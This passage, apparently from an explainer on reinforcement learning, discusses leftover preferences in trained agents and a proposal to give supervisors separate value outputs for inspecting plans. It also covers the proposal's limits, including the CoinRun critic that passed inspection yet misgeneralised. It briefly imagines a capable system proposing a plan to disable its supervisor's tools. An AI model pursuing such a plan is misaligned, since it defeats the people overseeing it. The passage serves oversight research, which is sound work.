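The agents also kept preferences from their first task after training on the second, even for features that did not affect the second reward. Reversing the order of the tasks could change an agent's final preferences. This makes it harder to infer an agent's goal from its critic. During the second task the critic learns to predict only the second reward, so a preference left from earlier training can affect the agent's choices without having its own value output.

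Exploration agents go through the same change gradually, because the novelty bonus is large early in training and shrinks later. Habits that formed under a large bonus might outlast it, and the agent would then still look curious even though its intrinsic value was low. This is a conjecture, because Brown and Young did not use a novelty bonus and their mazes are far simpler than an Atari game.

Their method could, however, help test what attracts the agent to the skulls. Researchers could give the trained agent a choice between a familiar skull and a safe room it has seldom visited, then between a moving hazard and a harmless moving object. Its choices would help distinguish an attraction to rare screens from an attraction to moving things or to danger itself.

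### Many value outputs for inspection

Some AI safety researchers want to use separate value outputs to help people supervise systems far more capable than game-playing agents. With a single value output, a supervisor could learn only that a plan rates highly. The number would look the same whether the plan was a harmless improvement or an attempt to disable the supervisor's tools.

Under the proposal, designers would keep the parts of the reward separate, for example a reward for following yesterday's instruction and another for following last week's. The system would learn a value output for each part with ordinary temporal-difference learning, add the outputs to compare plans, and train its policy on the total as before. A supervisor could then see which part of the reward made a plan attractive. The extra outputs should add little computation, since they can share layers the system already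 needs.

Separate value heads would also make the agent easier to adjust. When designers change a reward, a single value head adapts slowly, because one-step temporal-difference learning carries the change back by about one step per attempt. On a 100-step route, the estimate at the start begins to move only after about 100 attempts. With separate heads, designers could set the weight of the unwanted reward's value to zero, and the total estimate would change at once.

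The system still chooses actions as an ordinary reinforcement learner with a single, more complicated objective would, because it must combine the outputs into one number before it can choose. But keeping the outputs separate lets people see each part and change the weights while the system is running, which they could not do with only a single number.

A more serious objection is that changing the weights leaves the policy unchanged, so the system would go on proposing the plans that the old reward taught it. Defenders reply that the system would reject those plans once it evaluated them, and that the dangerous plans are new and clever ones, which it would be unlikely to carry out without checking its value estimates. This reply works for a system that chooses by the weighted sum, as Agent57 does, but not for a PPO agent, where a new weight would have no effect until further training. The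 new total would also estimate the old policy's value under the new weights, so it could undervalue a plan that a retrained system would carry out differently, as happened with the player who could stop before the two doors.

Separate value heads would not distinguish ends from means either. In the maze with keys and chests, the output of a head for the chest reward would be high both for an agent about to open a chest and for one collecting keys it will never use. The heads divide the forecast by which reward will arrive, so a supervisor worried about the steps the agent takes toward that reward would need another method.

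Training also has to keep each output tied to its own reward. If designers corrected only the sum, as MEME does, the labels a supervisor reads could stop matching the outputs. Even well-trained outputs would need testing outside the training conditions. The CoinRun critic would have passed any inspection on the original levels, where a high value at the end wall was correct.
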